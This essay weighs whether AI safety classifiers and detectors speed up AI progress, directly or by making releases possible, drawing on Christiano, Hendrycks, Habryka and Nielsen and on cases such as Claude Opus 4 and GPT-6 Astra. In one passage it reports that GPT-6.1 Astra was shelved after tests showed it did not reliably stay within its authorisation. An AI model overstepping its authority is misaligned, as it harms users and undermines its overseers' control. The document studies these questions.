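|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |

The scores look low partly because the measure is strict. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

OpenAI's own internal test suggests that training for the task mattered far more than model size. Safeguard training improved accuracy by 11.5 points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger one. The larger model, about six times the size, scored only 0.4 points higher than the smaller one before this training and 2.7 points higher after it. After training, the smaller model also did about as well as gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model, which scored 43.2%. Every model in the test can reason, so the results don't show how much reasoning helps.

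According to TechInformed, OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better than reasoning-based guards on some complex risks, and that the guards may be too slow or expensive to run on everything.

Researchers have since tried to make guards reason more reliably or with less computation. *ConsisGuard* (2026) trains a guard on explanations written by a teacher model, so the guard gains some of the teacher's ability. *SingGuard* (2026) can answer quickly, reason at length, or start quickly and reason further only when a case needs it. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces written reasoning with computation inside the model. Its three versions, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, take 27 to 57 milliseconds per routine decision, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning.

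Of these, *RealGuard* comes closest to work that might spill over, because more efficient reasoning would be valuable in almost any model. Hendrycks and Mazeika include efficiency in their list of general capabilities. Research on guards would contribute to capability if it produced a technique for this that also worked for maths or programming, but not if the technique came from general models in the first place.

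### Narrow harms and broad ones

So far, detectors have gained capability from general models more than the reverse. For example, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models and later turned them into guards. Anyone who wanted a capable open model could already use the originals, so the guards probably added little to what other developers could build.

Narrow harms also don't seem to require an especially capable detector. Recognising that a text concerns nerve agents is usually much easier than writing a recipe that works. Redwood's filter missed only two of 2,447 injuries, though it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. The probes that help guard Claude are of a kind that needs about 20,000 times less computation than even a small separate classifier. Developers need a better detector when they want to catch nearly everything with few false alarms, though a two-stage system like Anthropic's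 can achieve some of this with existing models.

Detecting broader harms can require more understanding. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on instructions for a household robot that implied some physical harm. In one, the speaker says the cat always settles on the stove when everyone leaves the kitchen and needs to learn that it isn't her spot, then asks the robot to turn the stove on. The guard had a leak rate of 69% under one written policy and 74% under another. Both policies used categories from existing guard models, so a policy written for robots might have helped. But reliably catching such a request requires inferring what will happen to the cat.

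Ball and colleagues give a harder example, a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics to cut costs. A detector for such plans would have to predict their consequences, and prediction and planning are both on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list. If current models couldn't predict consequences well enough, a safety team that improved them would be doing capability research. Other developers would also want the improved models, since a system that can foresee how a plan will go wrong could help choose better plans.

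A research team can check how much its detector depends on recent advances by rebuilding it on an older or smaller model. OpenAI's comparison of the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter guards is a rough version of this test, and the smaller guard did almost as well. If a detector works only with the newest model, the team has benefited from capability research without necessarily adding to it. The risk of spillover is greatest when even the newest model is too weak and the team builds a better one itself.

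## Do detectors speed up AI by making release possible?

A weapons filter could speed up AI even if it teaches nobody how to build a better model, because it could let a company sell a model it would otherwise have kept back. The sales pay for chips and researchers, and a popular product can make rivals hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now put classifiers around their strongest public models, so this kind of spillover exists, though estimates of its size are little more than informed guesses. Detectors could cause more of it than retraining does, because a developer can often add a detector to a finished model more easily than it can retrain the model.

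### An argument under an interview

In January 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that AI capabilities and AI alignment were "almost the same thing". According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he thought progress on each had helped the other. This led to an argument in the LessWrong comments under the transcript between Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI.

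Christiano partly agreed with Altman. He gave robustness and human feedback as examples of safety work that also improves capability, and he thought it would be a mistake to avoid such work. Hendrycks repeated his view that most research on adversarial robustness and anomaly detection has no such side effect, and said the same of transparency. He wanted researchers to follow a working rule of keeping side effects on capability minimal instead of weighing safety against capability in each case, since competition and wishful thinking would distort their judgement. He cited InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had retrained on human preferences, as a warning. He thought it had made ChatGPT arrive much sooner, which made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI.

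Christiano argued that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes AI products more valuable. He said the same about honesty, because a company like Google can't easily deploy a system that confidently states falsehoods.

Hendrycks granted the commercial value but counted only effects on general capabilities, which researchers can measure. He quoted an earlier passage in which he accepted that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, so safety work could bring dangerous AI closer without improving capabilities. He considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also argued that worrying about every such effect would rule out too much, because even warning people about AI might attract investment.

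He split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, which he defined narrowly as reporting what the model internally represents as true. He counted only accuracy as a capability. On this view, a lie detector would be safety work even if it helped Google sell a chatbot, whereas a detector of factual errors would be closer to the verifiers that make models better at maths.

A weapons filter that allows a release has an externality by Christiano's count but not by Hendrycks's. But Hendrycks's complaint about InstructGPT was largely about the effects of releasing a popular product, which were competition from Google and billions in investment. He could reply that InstructGPT also made the model more helpful, which is on his list of capabilities, and that a weapons filter doesn't. Yet a filter that allowed an equally popular product would lead to the same investment and competition.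 It seems better to count the release effect and then ask how large it is.

### Less than one per cent?

Christiano counted the effect but thought it too small to matter much when choosing safety projects. He proposed judging research by roughly

$$\text{safety progress}-X\times\text{acceleration of AI},$$

where $X$ is the rate at which one trades the two. He preferred a project with ten units of safety and one of capability to a project with one unit of safety and none of capability. If a unit of capability counts as a unit of acceleration, that preference is right whenever $X$ is below nine.

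Christiano also roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less, since they aren't trying to speed anything up. Over a decade, a 1% speedup comes to about five weeks.

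This reasoning works better for new ideas than for releases. It starts from the number of people doing the work, but a small team that builds a classifier could make it possible to release a product that a whole company has spent a year on. The team speeds up the release only if the company would otherwise have kept the model back, and in that case the team's share of the workforce is a poor guide to its effect. The size of the release effect therefore depends mostly on how firmly the company would have held to its own conditions for release, which outsiders can rarely tell.

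A third person in the discussion thought Christiano was underrating safety researchers, who seemed to produce some of the field's most valuable ideas, such as human feedback. Christiano answered that the field has consistently overrated clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had done so mainly by helping to correct that mistake sooner, especially through GPT-3, and that this was deliberate.

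He also blamed the excitement about ChatGPT on OpenAI's decision to release it free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. He argued that critics should therefore object to a company's decision to create publicity, not to the safety research that made its product usable. That is sound advice about whom to blame, but it doesn't show that the research had no effect, because a company can't attract 100 million users with a product it is afraid to release.

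### What did human feedback do for ChatGPT?

Later that month, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had worked on it because he expected more ambitious alignment methods to need the same ingredients, and because it is hard to study the failures of a method nobody has built. On whether it had sped up AI, he argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' revenue, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and that it might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

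Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the main critic in the comments on the essay. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought something like $10 billion of extra investment into AI. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, which UBS analysts called the fastest growth of any consumer internet app they could recall.

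Christiano first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he accepted it once it became clear that Habryka was defining AI investment broadly, at $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. He estimated that such an increase in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Counting other effects, he estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft. They had started out disagreeing about whether the effect was trivial or enormous, and ended with estimates that differed by a factor of four to eight. All of these estimates were guesses, and neither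 side had data on how investment turns into progress.

The two also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers that people had rated highly, and another, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest margin. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have differed in their original training data.

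Habryka found support for his view in Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023 and that soon became notorious for its hostile replies. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought its behaviour made it unsellable. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Even so, average quality on ordinary questions may be the wrong comparison, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also has to consider its worst answers, especially once users try to provoke them. Safety training may improve those answers more than benchmark scores indicate.

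Altman said in an interview that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months before OpenAI built its own chat product, and that he had expected someone else to build one. A commenter recalled that OpenAI had long banned most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which may help explain why nobody had. If so, OpenAI's own rules had been delaying the effect of release on AI progress, and relaxing them mattered as well as any improvement in the model.

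One objection to Christiano's defence was that his work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by improving capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. The same reply applies to classifiers. If a rival would have built the same filter six months later, the filter's inventors can take credit for six months of protection but are also responsible for up to six months of earlier release.

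### Do small accelerations grow?

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture disputes Christiano's claim that others would soon have done the same work. It argues that markets approach efficiency only when many well-informed people compete, and that few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT. It also feared that a small speedup early in a period of exponential growth could have large consequences later.

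Commenters disputed the last point with some simple mathematics. Suppose capability grows exponentially at a rate $g$ and an invention raises it once by a share $s$. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

$$\Delta t=\frac{\ln(1+s)}{g}.$$

If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5% brings each milestone forward by about 26 days, however distant the milestone is, even though the gain in capability keeps growing. The time saved grows only if the invention raises the growth rate, which a release might do if it permanently attracted more money and people. This is why Habryka worried more about the race than about the first $10 billion.

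Christiano expected slower progress later to offset part of any acceleration. If companies held back impressive products, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more hurriedly once they noticed. In a later discussion, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chip factories, training researchers and scaling up investment also take time. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI were worth twice as much for safety research as a year now, the half-year gained later would make up for the year lost now. The numbers were only illustrative, and he still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

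Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, found the essay thoughtful but thought Christiano was only partly facing up to how much his work would hasten dangerous AI. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argued that newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. He compared practical alignment work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, which is part of what makes the weapon possible because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

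Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extends this into an argument about incentives. Companies will pay for safety that makes their products acceptable to customers, governments and the press, and he calls this market-supplied safety. It reduces some risks, but he believes the greatest danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the destructive power it would give to whoever uses it, and that market-supplied safety brings this power closer without protecting society against it. He suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, such as in government or in defences against pandemics.

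Most of Nielsen's examples involve training, but his test doesn't distinguish between training and detection. A classifier that lets a company sell its strongest model makes the company more powerful, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. By contrast, a classifier that screens orders for synthetic DNA would pass the test, because it would protect people whichever AI company had helped the customer.

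But his argument doesn't show how large the effect is, and it is less persuasive if the developer would have released the model without the safeguard. To find out whether the developer would have, one has to look at particular releases.

### Models that came with classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's policy required extra safeguards before releasing such a model, and classifiers were a central part of them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, didn't need ASL-3 protections.

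Taken at its word, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or find another safeguard if the classifiers hadn't worked. Anthropic had already described its first classifiers earlier that year, and they were ready in time, so nobody can observe how long a delay would have lasted.

The release of Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with added safeguards, is closer to an example of a delay that ended. By then, Mythos-class models had been restricted for almost three months. That doesn't measure how much sooner the classifiers made release possible, because Anthropic also used the time to develop the model further, test it and prepare to serve many more customers. Without adequate classifiers, Anthropic might have waited a year, trained the model to refuse more, or lowered its standards after a month.

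OpenAI strengthened both trained refusals and monitoring before releasing GPT-6 Astra, so one can't credit the release to either alone. *Path to Astra* identifies the model as OpenAI's first to reach the company's Critical level of risk in computer security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI reserved the full set of cyber tools for a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Restricting access to vetted testers, which is neither detection nor retraining, may have been just as important.

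### A model whose behaviour held it back

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that classifiers aren't always enough to make release possible. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

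OpenAI already monitored its agents and put classifiers on its public models, yet it kept this one back, probably because an agent overstepping its authority is harder to filter than a weapons recipe. A recipe for nerve gas looks much the same whoever asks for it, but deleting a folder or logging in to a server may be what one user wants and a serious breach for another. The detector therefore has to work out what the user has permitted. If the agent oversteps often, an effective detector will interrupt it often, and customers won't pay much for an agent that keeps stopping mid-job.

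In a case like this, retraining could do more than detection to make release possible. Training the model to respect its limits would remove the obstacle to selling it and would also let it finish more tasks, which is a direct gain in capability. OpenAI similarly describes alignment as the primary lever for such problems and monitoring as an additional layer. This is only one case, and the public account of it is short. OpenAI might have shelved the model for commercial reasons as well, or might later release it with better monitoring and no change in its training.

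The cases suggest that the remedy needed for release depends on the kind of failure. Classifiers can make release possible when the failure is rare in ordinary use, easy to recognise and confined to a few subjects, as with instructions for making weapons. When the failure occurs throughout the model's everyday work, a company probably has to fix the model.

### Adding a safeguard to a finished model

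When either a detector or retraining would fix the problem, a detector has practical advantages that could allow an earlier release. One team can build it while another is still training the model. If testers find a new jailbreak a week before the launch, the developer can update the detector and check whether it catches the attack without blocking too many harmless requests. A careful developer that retrained the model instead would also have to repeat many other tests.

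A detector also lets a company sell the same model to different customers under different conditions. Anthropic can offer Mythos 5 to a vetted security firm and Fable 5 to everyone else without maintaining two sets of weights. A company could instead train a cautious version and a permissive one, but it would have to test both, and the cautious version might be worse at unrelated tasks.

Leaving the model unchanged limits a detector's direct effect but probably increases its release effect, because customers get the model's full ability on every request the detector lets through. If a company could make its model acceptable only through retraining that cut its reasoning accuracy by a tenth, the safe version would be less attractive to customers and bring in less money for the next model. Someone who cares only about slowing AI down might therefore prefer retraining, though that would be a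 strange reason to choose a worse safety method.

Detectors have a speed advantage over narrow retraining, such as teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but not over training that improves the product as a whole. Retraining on human preferences made chatbots into products that people wanted to use, whereas a weapons filter makes an already popular product acceptable to its maker. The retraining probably increases sales far more than the filter does.

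The advantage also disappears for open-weight models, because anyone can download the model and run it without the classifier. A trained refusal is part of the weights, but it isn't secure either. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that fine-tuning an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, for a developer who wants to release weights responsibly, filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be more useful than either remedy.

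### From wider access to faster progress

Releasing a model can raise AI capability later, through money, user data and competition, but it doesn't immediately make the model more capable. The effect of money is the easiest to estimate, at least for a hypothetical example.

Suppose a classifier lets a company release a model three months early, and the model earns the company an extra $1 billion a month in that time. If the company spends half of this on AI development, it adds $1.5 billion, or 0.3%, to the investment of an industry that invests $500 billion a year. Christiano's conversion, in which an extra 2–5% of investment saves one or two weeks, would put the acceleration at about a day. Extrapolating from Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT in the same way would put it at about a week.

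The true figure could be smaller. Many customers would have bought an older model from the same company in the meantime, so not all of the revenue is new. Others would have gone to a competitor, which would also have spent some of their money on AI. But the figure could also be larger, because investors respond to expected profits as well as current ones, and a company with a striking product can raise billions of dollars before earning that much from it. ChatGPT's influence on Google had little to do with OpenAI's earnings at the time.

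But part of the effect of ChatGPT's release came from surprise, because it showed most of the world what language models could do, and that can't happen every year. A classifier that lets the next Claude or GPT model go on sale a little sooner is likely to have a much smaller effect on investment, even if the model is far more capable, because the AI race is already well under way.

Keeping a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from using it. If the company's researchers can already use the model to write code and run experiments, a public release doesn't speed up that work. Safeguards that allow a company to use a model internally might speed up AI more. A monitor that made OpenAI confident enough to resume the delayed parts of Astra's development would have affected capability much more directly than a filter on the finished product.
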